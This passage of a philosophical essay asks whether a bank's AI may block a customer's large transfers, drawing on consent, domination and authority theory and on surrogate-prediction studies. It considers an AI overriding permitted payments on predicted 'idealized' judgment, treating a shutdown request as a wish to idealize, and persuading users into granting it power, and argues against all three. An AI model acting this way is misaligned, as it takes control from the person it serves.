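A power of attorney is broader and more formal. Ana signs a document that lets her sister deal with the bank in her name, and the bank treats what the sister does as Ana's own act. An ordinary power ends if Ana loses the mental capacity to make such decisions, while a "lasting" power in England or a "durable" one in the United States continues. As long as Ana has capacity, she can cancel the power, and she can still use the account herself. Even if her sister thinks the restaurant is a terrible idea, she can't use the document to stop Ana from paying for it. So a power of attorney that extended to investments could cover the case in which Ana is trekking, but not the case in which she refuses.

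In an advance directive, a person accepts or refuses certain medical treatments in case she later becomes unable to decide. She gives the instruction to doctors she may never have met. While she has capacity, she can rewrite it, and what she says at the bedside overrides it. The hard cases arise when she has lost capacity and seems to want something other than what she wrote.

A Ulysses contract is made for that conflict. Homer's Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. Someone with bipolar disorder may agree while well that doctors should treat her during a future episode even if she refuses. Dutch mental health law provides for such agreements. Milder versions exist for people whose capacity nobody doubts. British gamblers can exclude themselves from licensed betting sites for at least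 six months, and they can't cancel early.

Ana's three-night rule is a mild Ulysses contract. The prior-permission view can therefore justify some interference that she objects to at the time, which was hard to justify with the self-sourced argument. But her permission covers only what she agreed to, so the AI may not hold the money for a fourth night even if it predicts that her idealized self would want it to. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can presume that consent in one domain carries over to another, and that a delegation's continued existence doesn't show that the person still authorizes it. If Ana set up the rule at twenty-five and forgot about it, its still being in place when she is fifty is weak evidence that she still wants it.

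The wording of the trigger matters too. If Ana had told the AI to ignore her orders whenever she was not thinking clearly, someone would have to judge when that was. White (2017), in *How Autonomy Can Legitimate Beneficial Coercion*, warns that calling a decision "not autonomous" lets carers override it without defending their paternalism. She imagines an injured marathon runner who wants experimental surgery with a 10% chance of repairing his leg and a 50% chance of putting him in a wheelchair. An assessor who doesn't share his love of running may find the choice so baffling that he decides the runner can't have understood the risks. An AI that expects Ana to lose her money could easily make the same mistake and treat the order itself as evidence of confusion. A trigger defined by a sum of money and a number of nights leaves much less room for this.

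### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

A signed document doesn't always settle whose wishes should prevail. The best-known dispute about this is between the American legal scholars Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever met. She painted the same picture again and again, and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the story. Dworkin asks what her carers should do if Margo, when still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she contracted once she had Alzheimer's. In another version, the document gives all her property to charity so that nobody can spend it on her care.

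Dworkin thinks that respecting Margo's autonomy requires carrying out the instructions she gave while competent, a form of respect he calls honoring her precedent autonomy. He distinguishes experiential interests in enjoying things and avoiding pain from critical interests in making a success of one's life by one's own standards. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions and character. Margo could do this when she was competent but no longer can, so on his view her contentment now does not cancel her earlier decision.

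In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser points out in reply that healthy people often know little about what dementia would be like for them, and that once they have it they can no longer learn more and reconsider. She also doubts that everyone cares about the overall shape of their life as Dworkin supposes, since many people take things as they come. Above all, she thinks the current patient has interests of her own. If Margo gets pneumonia and antibiotics would return her to her painting, withholding them would sacrifice someone who is enjoying her life to earlier wishes formed out of fear of that life. Dresser also raises the possibility that severe dementia changes a person so much that the woman who signed has no special claim to decide for the current patient.

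Dworkin better explains why people write directives, since a directive that can be overridden by any later sign of contentment protects very little. But Dresser's point about ignorance is hard to dismiss, and it remains a problem for an AI that follows idealized judgment. The AI would have to choose between what the competent Margo would have signed had she known what dementia was like and what the present Margo would want if she could think more clearly. The second option may not make much sense, because a Margo who could think clearly would not be in the present Margo's situation.

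Dworkin puts Margo's earlier decision above her later wish because she has since lost capacity, and he accepts that a competent person may revoke what she signed. Dresser gives even more weight to the person as she is now. So when Ana is at home and competently rejects an old instruction, neither view gives a reason to hold her to it permanently.

Dworkin and Dresser might disagree about Ana at eighty-five. Suppose that at sixty she told the AI to save her money for her grandchildren's education, and now, with dementia, she delights in giving flowers to everyone in her building. Dworkin's argument supports saving the money, at least if the instruction expressed something central to her life. Dresser's supports letting her give the flowers. Both wishes come from the actual Ana, so requiring her real permission doesn't settle which one the AI should follow.

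### Whether Ana controls the power to block her

Even when only one self is involved, consent at the start may not be enough. The political philosopher Philip Pettit revived the Roman idea that a free person is one who has no master. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he rejects two justifications of state power: that it benefits citizens, and that its officials are expert and virtuous. Both would justify a kindly despot, and the second resembles the claim Estlund attacks. Pettit also doesn't base the state's legitimacy on each citizen's consent. He thinks citizens should share equally in controlling what the state does, and that a legitimate state should give them ways to contest its laws.

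Pettit's test for private power also concerns control. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he counts removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or credibly threatening to do so, as interference. Someone dominates her if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they use it and whether or not she knows. He is most concerned with choices that matter for living well in a given society, including managing one's own affairs and having access to material resources. Ana's choice about her savings is surely one of them.

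If the AI may block whatever it predicts Ana's idealized self would reject, it fails the test well before March. Suppose it would stop one payment in five hundred. The other 499 go through only because the AI allows them. It would have the same power over her if it agreed with her every time, so the objection from domination applies even if its predictions are accurate and it never blocks a payment.

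*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) retells Pettit's example of an arrangement that would pass the test. I give you the key to my alcohol cabinet and make you promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after I ask. When you make me wait, you restrict my choice, but on my terms, so you don't dominate me. If you make me wait out of spite, or even for my own good, you do dominate me. Ana's three-night rule works like this agreement. A permanent block based on her predicted judgment is closer to a friend keeping the key because he has decided that I drink too much.

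Ana's values determine the AI's decisions, which its defender could call control, but she can't use those values to change a decision she dislikes. Pettit insists that a check on power must be external to whoever holds the power. The AI's fidelity to Ana is like a considerate master's goodwill, because it lasts only until someone changes it. The bank could update the procedure tonight, and the same values would then produce a different answer tomorrow.

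Even if software can't dominate anyone, the bank can dominate her through the AI. Pettit's definition of domination covers collective agents as well as individuals, so it is enough that the bank can set or change the rule by which the AI blocks her. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will, so they can't be dominating agents, and that rule by algorithm might even reduce domination by leaving less to human discretion. But Sparks and Jayaram add that customers must be able to challenge a bank's lending algorithm, because otherwise the algorithm may simply transmit its creators' will.

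To have control, Ana would need, among other things, notice both when she grants the power and whenever the AI uses it. If her brother's deadline is Friday, a message on Monday that the AI is holding her transfer gives her time to respond, but a message on Saturday comes too late. She would also need reasons specific enough to dispute. "This doesn't reflect your long-term goals" gives her nothing to argue with, but if she is told "we estimated that backing your brother is worth 50,000 to you", she can say that the figure is wrong.

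She would need to be able to appeal the block to someone outside the bank who could order the money released. If the bank's own AI heard the appeal, the check would again be internal, and an appeal that took ten working days would come too late for the restaurant. She would also need to be able to withdraw the AI's power to block her without losing her account. If she had chosen a delay, withdrawing that power could reasonably take as long as the delay.

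Ana may have a formal right to withdraw her permission that doesn't work in practice. The AI might treat "turn this off" as one more wish to idealize, and predict that a wiser Ana would leave it on. Then she could withdraw her permission only with the AI's permission. Any right to revoke therefore must not be subject to idealization, and the AI must obey when she uses it, even if it predicts that she will regret it.

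Exit can also become nominal in less dramatic ways, for example if every bank licenses the same system, or if the AI has managed her money for so long that she no longer knows how to do it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI in companies, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off. If Ana's screen offers "keep saving", "invest 20,000" and "talk to an adviser", and hides the full transfer three menus down, she still has the right to decide but has lost much of the control.

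Simpson doubts that anyone can satisfy Pettit's test completely. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could together interfere with a slave, though none could do so alone. He argues that the slave depends on their goodwill even if all three are kind. Ana's safeguards have the same weakness, because the bank and the outside reviewer could always collude. Pettit could reply that domination holds between one agent and another, so a power that nobody can use alone is not domination. Simpson thinks this reply fails, and that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue. He may be right that perfect control is impossible. But Pettit now asks only for enough security that a person has no good reason to fear or defer to those with power over her, and an outside reviewer gives Ana more security than the bank's good intentions do.

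### When the AI argues for its own power

Ana's permission is supposed to be independent of the AI's judgment, and it would be much less independent if the AI had talked her into it. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so permission the AI got by misleading her would fail his test from the start. Honest persuasion is different, and Ana's brother is presumably good at it too. But the more persuasive an AI is, the less her agreement shows about what she would have wanted without it.

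Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI systems can be very persuasive. *Chatbots Win the Debate* (Bailey 2025) describes an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which 900 participants debated online against either another person or GPT-4. In some of the debates, the debaters received basic facts about their opponents, such as age, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it was the more persuasive side in about 64% of the debates in which human and machine were not equally persuasive. A bank's AI would know far more about Ana than her age and politics.

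The result was closer in *This House Debates AI*, where Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. It won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21. But the judges were onlookers, and nobody measured whether the model changed its opponents' minds.

The largest test, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen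 the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers.

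Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mostly to speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were bad at noticing when a partner was making things up. This is worrying for consent, because people can't weigh the reasons for granting a power if they can't tell which are true.

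Nobody in these experiments gave an AI authority over anything, and £1 is far less than 200,000. The participants were paid to take part, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. The effects also faded in the first three experiments. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. In the charity experiment, they detected no remaining effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

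A permission can remain in force after the opinion behind it has faded. If an AI persuades Ana in January to let it block large transfers, she may have lost her enthusiasm by November, but the AI will still be able to block them. The results suggest that someone other than the AI or the bank could explain the arrangement to her, and that the permission could lapse after six months unless she renewed it without another sales conversation. Slowing the AI down would help less than one might expect, because the slowed AI still matched coached debaters, who moved people by nearly ten points.

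### Why an unvoiced judgment does not take the place of a grant

The defender of idealized judgment can use this evidence too. Ana may give her permission after choosing from a restricted menu, with a poor understanding of the risks, and after fourteen minutes of skilful argument. The defender can ask why that permission should count for more than a well-informed judgment that nobody manipulated, merely because she never voiced that judgment.

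Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts from the same discomfort. He thinks consent matters enormously but is also suspect, because people give it in particular circumstances, often with few options. Handing a robber your wallet doesn't make it his, however eagerly you do it. But Enoch's explanation of why consent matters also explains why a better judgment can't simply replace it. To run their own lives, people need the power to change what others may do to them. He observes that if someone's consent makes no difference to what others may do with her things, she doesn't really own them. If a prediction about Ana could open and close her account whatever she said, she wouldn't really own the savings. Sovereignty, in Enoch's sense, depends on the power to consent, and an unvoiced judgment is not a use of that power.

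But sovereignty doesn't make every grant of permission valid. A surgeon needs informed consent to operate, but a competent patient can refuse for a silly reason or for none, because refusing, unlike consenting, gives no one power over her. By the same standard, Ana's permission should count for little if she thought the AI would only send her reminders, or if it had invented the figures that convinced her. The defender is right to distrust such a permission. But if it fails, the AI is like a surgeon whose consent form turns out to be worthless. He can't justify operating by saying that the patient would have signed a valid form if she had been better informed, at least while she is awake and he can ask her again.

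## The view that a large gap in competence can justify overruling her

Parents don't need a toddler's permission to pull her away from a hot stove. They know better than she does, and most people accept this as a large part of the answer to "what makes you boss?" If the same answer worked for an AI, its defender could say that the AI is much better with money than Ana is, without appealing to her signature or her idealized self.

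Inferring that a large gap in competence justifies overruling Ana would be the expert/boss fallacy unless the AI also met some further condition. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposes such conditions, and so does Estlund in later work. Raz's are about authority, and Estlund's are about when one person may interfere with another, which is closer to legitimacy. An AI that blocks Ana's transfer and expects her to put up with it would need to meet both sets.

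### Authority as a service

In Raz's account, someone with authority can put other people under duties by telling them what to do. A duty combines a reason to do as directed with a reason to set aside some of the considerations against it. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, gives the stock example of a law about which side of the road to drive on. A driver who accepts the law doesn't weigh it against the convenience of the other lane on each trip.

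According to Raz's normal justification thesis, the usual way to establish that one person has authority over another is to show that the other would probably comply better with the reasons she already has by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Drivers, for example, already have reason to avoid collisions, and they avoid more of them by obeying a common rule about which side to drive on than by each choosing a side.

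Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two conditions that accompany Raz's normal justification thesis. The dependence thesis requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The independence condition limits authority to matters on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.

On this account, an AI could have authority over Ana without following her idealized judgment. Raz thinks people's reasons are facts that hold whether or not anyone believes in them. The AI would have to get Ana's reasons right, and what she would think after a month of reflection would at most be evidence of them. Her consent would hardly matter either. Raz allows that consent can be enough to justify an authority that nearly meets his conditions, but he thinks an authority that fully meets them doesn't need it.

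The independence condition gives Ana some protection. Raz thinks people partly create their own moral world through their projects, commitments and relationships, and that this sometimes gives them a reason to decide for themselves even when someone else would decide better. If Ana is choosing between two savings accounts that differ only in their fees, she gains nothing by working it out herself. The restaurant is different, because her decision is partly about what she is willing to risk for her brother. Many decisions fall between these. How much she should save for old age, for example, depends partly on arithmetic and partly on the kind of old age she wants.

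Someone has to decide which matters are Ana's to settle, and the defender may claim that the AI is better at that too. Raz's condition depends on what is actually better, so the AI's opinion wouldn't determine whether the condition is met. But an AI that acted on its own opinion would take over every decision it wrongly classed as technical.

### A financial expert with no right to obedience

The philosopher Stephen Darwall has a counterexample to Raz that comes close to Ana's case. Darwall has good reason to save for his retirement. He supposes that he would do best to simply follow a financial expert's directives, and that he has no sufficient reason to do otherwise. The expert then seems to meet Raz's normal justification thesis. Yet she has no right to his obedience, and he has no obligation to obey her. If he ignores her, he is imprudent but does her no wrong.

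For Darwall, authority involves having someone to answer to. In an example from a review of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint*, a sergeant orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid and the private ignores it, he has in some sense wronged the sergeant, who may hold him to account. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls the private's reason for complying "second-personal" because it depends on another person's authority to make a demand of him. According to the abstract of *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall thinks Raz supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If I would do better by treating you as my superior, I have a reason to treat you that way, but that doesn't make you my superior.

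If Ana ignores the AI and makes the payment at a branch, she may be foolish, but she doesn't owe the AI an apology or an explanation. She might owe the bank one if she had promised it three nights' notice of any large payment, but only because of the promise. The defender could say that Ana answers to her future self, who will be short of money at sixty. Perhaps she does, but then her future self has the complaint, and the AI still has no claim to her obedience.

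Raz replied that he agreed about the expert but did not think she was a counterexample. She has epistemic authority, so her opinion is a good reason for Darwall to believe that a certain fund is the best one. Once he believes it, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, so she no longer meets the normal justification thesis. On McBride's reconstruction of this reply, the thesis does not apply to an instruction that leaves both parties knowing the same thing about the matter at hand. Raz contrasts such cases with instructions that coordinate people or fix a vague boundary. The traffic law belongs with these, since nobody could have known that they should drive on the left before the law required it.

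This reply successfully defends Raz's account, but it doesn't justify giving an AI authority over Ana's savings. The AI doesn't coordinate her with anyone when it tells her that the restaurant is a bad investment. If she believes it, she knows what it knows, and the AI has only given good advice. If she doesn't believe it, the AI still knows something she doesn't, so the thesis might still apply. But it would be odd if distrusting the advice gave Ana a duty to obey that a more trusting customer didn't have.

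McBride also points out that Raz takes the expert's directive to be conditional, as in "if you are going to invest in a pension fund, choose this one." To tell Darwall unconditionally to invest in it, the expert would need to know far more, including what else he might do with the money and how much he cares about doing it. Ana's AI gives an unconditional instruction when it tells her to keep the 200,000. It would need to know what her brother's chance is worth to her, which is what they disagree about.

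### Estlund's two conditions

Estlund thinks we have a right against paternalism, and in the 2019 draft of *Epistocratic Paternalism* he asks what limits that right. He relies on the claim that preventing a person's mistakes is not necessarily enough to justify interfering with her, which leaves room for cases in which it is enough. Some people hold the stronger view that interfering with someone to save her from a mistake is wrong partly because of that motive.

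He describes those cases with a "competence gap proviso", which requires that the person be below some threshold of competence and that the interference do enough to avoid serious error. The abstract of the published *Epistocratic Paternalism* gives much the same conditions and, like the draft, uses children as the clear example. A four-year-old can't judge traffic, and an adult who holds her hand at the kerb prevents a serious mistake.

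The proviso's name is a little misleading, as Estlund admits, because a gap alone doesn't satisfy it. The weaker party's own competence matters too. He says that one person may not interfere with a "quite competent agent" on the ground that he is even better. People don't have numerical competence scores, but suppose they did, and the threshold for being quite competent were 40 out of 100. A parent who scores 60 could then interfere with a child who scores 30. An AI that scores 99 could not interfere with Ana, who scores 65, although the gap is 34 points in her case and only 30 in the child's.

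Estlund thinks the right against paternalism may rest on a person's sovereignty over her own life and still have limits that depend on her competence. This is a fair challenge to the view that Ana's right to the final say always settles the matter. Suppose that after a stroke Ana forgets each evening that she has already sent her brother money, and sends it again. Under the proviso, an AI would have a good case for stopping the fourth payment, whether or not she had agreed to this beforehand and whatever her idealized self would think.

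The proviso permits someone to decide for her, but it doesn't specify the standard for deciding. So a defender who relies on the competence gap can stop treating her idealized self as a source of permission and still use it as a guide, as when Ana was trekking.

The proviso also leaves open who may interfere. Estlund says young children may be interfered with "at least by certain agents". A stranger who is excellent with children may grab a toddler running into the road, but he may not take her home and put her to bed because her parents are careless about bedtimes. Parents have a relationship with the child and a responsibility for her that a more competent stranger lacks. So even if Ana fell below the threshold, her bank's AI would need some reason why it should step in rather than her sister or a court-appointed guardian.

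### When the AI is more capable than any adult

A sufficiently capable AI would easily meet the condition about improvement, since it could prevent serious errors by almost anyone, including Ana's accountant. Whether it would be justified in overruling someone would then depend on the threshold, which Estlund leaves open. He raises the same question about voting, where everyone accepts some threshold, since children can't vote. He asks what justifies the conventional threshold and rules out a significantly higher one.

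It is more plausible that a four-year-old is below the threshold because of what she can't yet do, such as keep a danger in mind or connect today's choice with next week, than because adults are so much better than she is. If the threshold depended on how well others can do, a capable enough AI would put every adult in a child's position, and a person's rights would depend on other people's abilities. Suppose everyone except Ana took a drug that doubled the quality of their judgment. She would lose control of her savings overnight, although she was as good with money as the day before. Estlund's remark about the quite competent agent also fits better with a threshold that depends only on a person's own abilities.

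A fixed threshold doesn't protect adults completely. Estlund speaks of someone being bad over a range of decisions, so a person can be competent at one kind of decision and incompetent at another. Ana understands a restaurant but might not understand an investment whose return depends on four hundred contracts that AI systems negotiated with one another. If much of the economy became like that, most adults would fall below the threshold for many financial decisions, even though neither they nor the threshold had changed. An AI might then have a case for overruling them, but whoever made the investments so hard to understand would have created the incompetence. Requiring sellers to offer investments that customers can understand would often be a better remedy than letting an AI decide for them.

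The threshold of competence might also rise with the stakes. For example, we let a ten-year-old choose her own ice cream but not refuse an operation. Some medical ethicists hold a similar view about adults, and think doctors should require more competence from a patient who refuses a life-saving treatment than from one who refuses a vitamin.

But Estlund's two conditions can explain the ten-year-old without a moving threshold. She is below the threshold in both cases, but only the operation involves a serious error. A better test is an adult who makes the same kind of choice at different stakes. Suppose Ana bets 20 at odds she understands, and later bets 200,000 at the same odds. She needs no more understanding for the larger bet, and we don't ordinarily think she needs someone else's approval for it. Adults may also marry, emigrate and join the army without showing that they would choose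 well.

If the competence threshold rose with the stakes, Ana would have authority only over minor decisions, not the ones that shape her life. This would conflict with Raz's independence condition, because many of the decisions it matters most for people to make themselves are important ones. More plausibly, high stakes justify more care in checking whether someone is above the threshold. A doctor may reasonably ask more questions when a patient's refusal of treatment is dangerous, and the AI may reasonably make sure Ana understands that she has a 70% chance of losing everything. Once it has done so, the size of the sum gives it no further reason to treat her as incompetent.

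Ana's right still isn't absolute. Estlund calls the right against interference presumptive, and much of his paper is about how much a comparable right to equal political power could weigh against a profoundly better alternative. The AI's defender could argue that a benefit that large would outweigh even a competent person's right to decide. Perhaps it would if Ana were about to sign away all her future earnings, but an expected loss of 80,000 in a good cause is not that serious.

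### Whether obeying would correct her mistakes

Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues against rule by experts without appealing to reasonable objectors. Viehoff grants that some people have better moral and political judgment than others. In his view, the only plausible argument for a duty to obey them is that obedience compensates for our own unreliability, much as Raz's drivers do better by following the law. But obedience can't compensate for a weak ability if we need that same ability to pick the right person to obey. So the argument works only if the subject can identify the expert and what the expert requires more reliably than she can judge the original question.

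A simple model shows what this involves. Suppose Ana is right about investments 70% of the time, a good AI is right 90% of the time, and a bad one 40%. She can't see which is which, and picks the good one with probability *p*. If she obeys the one she picks, she will be right

0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

of the time. This is better than 70% only if *p* is more than 0.6. If a bad AI were never right, *p* would have to be more than 0.7/0.9, or about 78%.

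Viehoff says that people must usually be quite a bit better at identifying the authority than at judging the matter itself. In the model, this is true when a wrongly chosen adviser is useless, but not when she is only less accurate than the right one. If even the bad AI were right 75% of the time, Ana would gain by obeying either one, so she wouldn't need to tell them apart. This seems to be the strongest argument from competence, because very capable AIs might all forecast restaurant failures better than any adult.

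Part of Viehoff's argument against expert rulers also doesn't apply here. A ruler needs authority over most of the people in a country, so most of them would have to recognize the same person as the expert. Viehoff thinks they won't, because people with different moral views will recognize different moral experts. Ana's AI needs authority only over Ana, so if it is an expert by her own standards, it doesn't matter that other people would choose a different one.

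### Which AI, and which report of her better judgment

Whether Ana can identify an expert depends on the question. Viehoff observes that we can recognize a good shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because we know whether the shoes fit. Ana can likewise judge a forecaster by results. If an AI gave a hundred restaurants a 30% chance of success and about thirty of them succeeded, that is good evidence that its odds are sound.

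Moral judgment is different, according to Viehoff. To assess someone's record on moral questions, I can only compare it with my own considered view. Questions about what Ana values seem to be similar. Suppose one AI uses calm reflection and reports that her idealized self would keep the savings, and another uses vivid imagining and reports that she would invest. The restaurant's success or failure wouldn't show which report was right, so Ana can choose between them only by asking herself how much her brother's chance is worth to her, which is the judgment the AI was supposed to correct.

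Viehoff suggests a partial solution in a note. When two people disagree and have to act quickly, one of them may find that she usually comes to agree with the other once she has had time to think. She can then recognize that the other is more reliable than she is under time pressure. Ana could keep a record of her disagreements with an AI. If a month later she had come to agree with it on seventeen out of twenty, she would have some reason to follow it when she has to act quickly. She would have to discount any cases in which the AI had persuaded her in the meantime.

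The record would help most when Ana has to decide by Friday and has had no time to think. It would help much less if she had already spent a month on the question and still wanted to invest, because her considered judgment is the standard she tested the AI against. It would not support a prediction about what she would think after ten years of study, since every case in it involves a month's reflection.

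Ana might follow an AI without judging its expertise. A child obeys her mother because she is her mother, and still benefits from the mother's better judgment. Viehoff calls such a policy opaque, because the child doesn't know what justifies the authority she accepts. Ana might likewise obey any AI with an official certificate. Viehoff doubts that this works for rulers, who have every incentive to acquire the badge without the expertise, while nobody can correct the people who trust it. But he notes that the state supervises parents to some extent. A regulator could supervise AIs too, and withdraw the certificate from one whose odds were wrong, so opaque obedience might work better for financial software than for politicians. The regulator would have more trouble checking an AI's report of what Ana would think her brother's chance was worth.

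The view faces a further problem when there are several good AIs to choose from. Viehoff argues that I have no reason to treat someone as my authority, even if she is better than I am, when I can just as reliably identify someone better still. The bank's AI controls Ana's account, but another company's AI might be more reliable, and a third might later surpass both. If authority came from competence, Ana's duty to obey would shift to whichever AI was best, but the bank would still have the power to block her payments.

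### Whether she has to believe it

Viehoff's argument depends on whether people as they actually are can identify the expert, not on whether an idealized version of them could. Raz sometimes seems to agree. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he says that an authority must be knowable to the people under it, because otherwise they can't reliably benefit from it. He compares following an authority to using a technical device. The person stays self-reliant because she uses her own judgment in deciding to use it.

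Kirby points out that Raz takes a different view of government. Elsewhere Raz says that Nazis and religious extremists, who may never accept a decent government's claims, are among the people we most need it to control, and that it has authority over them anyway. Kirby argues that Raz can't hold both views. If people must be able to see that an authority is legitimate, governments lack authority over many of their opponents, but if people needn't be able to see this, authority no longer preserves everyone's self-reliance.

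The choice matters for Ana, who has studied the AI's reasons and record and still doesn't think it knows better than she does what to do about her brother. If the AI can have authority over her only when she can recognize that authority from her own point of view, it probably has none on this question. If she needn't be able to recognize it, the AI could have authority over her without her being able to see why.

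Raz tries to avoid the choice by saying that people of normal capacities can "in principle" understand any justified principle. Kirby asks what this means for John Rawls if Robert Nozick's libertarian theory were true. Rawls might have studied the theory for years and still rejected it. To say that he would have accepted it if he had started with different beliefs is only to say that someone unlike Rawls would have accepted it. The same goes for Ana if the defender says that she could recognize the AI's authority in principle. The person who would recognize it is an improved Ana, so the defender who hoped to do without the idealized self needs her to explain why the actual Ana is bound.

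Estlund's proviso is also in tension with Viehoff's argument, because the proviso allows interference with people whose competence is low, while Viehoff requires the person who obeys to be good at identifying whom to obey. Someone who keeps sending the same payment because she has forgotten the last one is unlikely to be good at comparing AIs. The proviso may permit the AI to stop her payments, but if she can't identify it as reliable, on Viehoff's account she has no duty to obey it.

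Many people are bad at something but good at choosing experts in it, as most of us are with medicine. But someone who can recognize a good doctor can also ask for her help, and Ana can appoint the AI that she recognizes as good. Viehoff holds that when an office has authority on grounds other than expertise, expertise is still a good reason for choosing who fills it, though it may not be a decisive one. So if Ana creates the position by giving her permission, she has good reason to give it to the AI with the best record.

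## How well a person's considered judgment can be predicted and checked

An AI can build a track record of reporting Ana's judgment only if somebody compares its reports with what Ana herself says. The AI is only passing on her decision as long as we can check with her. If nobody can ever ask her, we have only the AI's word for what she thinks, so in practice the AI decides.

Whether anyone can check the AI's answer depends on which of Ana's judgments it claims to report. Her present answer is what she would say today, and the bank can get it by asking her. Her considered answer is what she would say after actually getting more information and taking time to think, and the bank can get it by informing her, waiting and asking again. Her idealized answer is what her fully idealized self would say, and the bank can't get it because Ana will never be fully idealized.

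People who build such systems have to decide early on what the system should predict. On a BMJ blog, a member of a group of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists describes this decision in planning a tool to help with resuscitation decisions. The group had to choose whether to train the tool to predict the instruction in a patient's file or the instruction she would have wanted there.

### Relatives guessing what patients want

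When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, who may be someone she named or her next of kin. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers describe an illness to a patient who can still decide, ask what treatment she would want, and separately ask the surrogate to guess her answer.

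*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviews 16 studies of how well surrogates predict the treatment patients would want, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios. In one scenario, patients imagined that they had been in a coma for months after a stroke and were unlikely to wake, and said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across all the scenarios, surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them.

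Studies of dementia scenarios give similar figures. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement between patients and surrogates is 71%, and the middle half of the results lie between 64% and 75%. The evidence on whether discussion improves surrogates' guesses is less clear for these scenarios. In one study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher guessed better than those who hadn't.

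A raw percentage can also overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. Another article called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* covers emergency treatment for strokes and includes 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates guessed right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, was 0.18.

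*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule that used no information about the individual's own views. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than surrogates' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because the scenarios that allowed a comparison were easier to predict.

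The rule did as well as the patients' families by relying on what most Americans want, so accuracy may not show that a report comes from the person herself. If Ana's bank announced that its AI was right about customers 78% of the time, the AI might have learned what is distinctive about each customer, or most customers might want similar things.

### Predictors built for one patient

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, religion and education. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction based on groups would not respect the patient's former autonomy. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues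 responded with a personalized version, a language model trained further on material from or about the individual patient.

This is close to what Ana's AI does. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which a model predicts that John would not want to be kept alive if he could no longer communicate with his family. The model cites a 1990 email in which John said so after a friend's father had a stroke. The family can check that the email exists and argue about how much it matters. A reason like this makes the report easier to examine, though it may not be what produced the prediction.

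Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a prototype when they wrote the 2026 article. The closest attempt is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used data that health records are likely to contain, and the third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. The significance of that figure depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 70% did, answering yes for everyone would be almost as accurate. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no clinic had adopted such a predictor eighteen years after the idea was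 first proposed.

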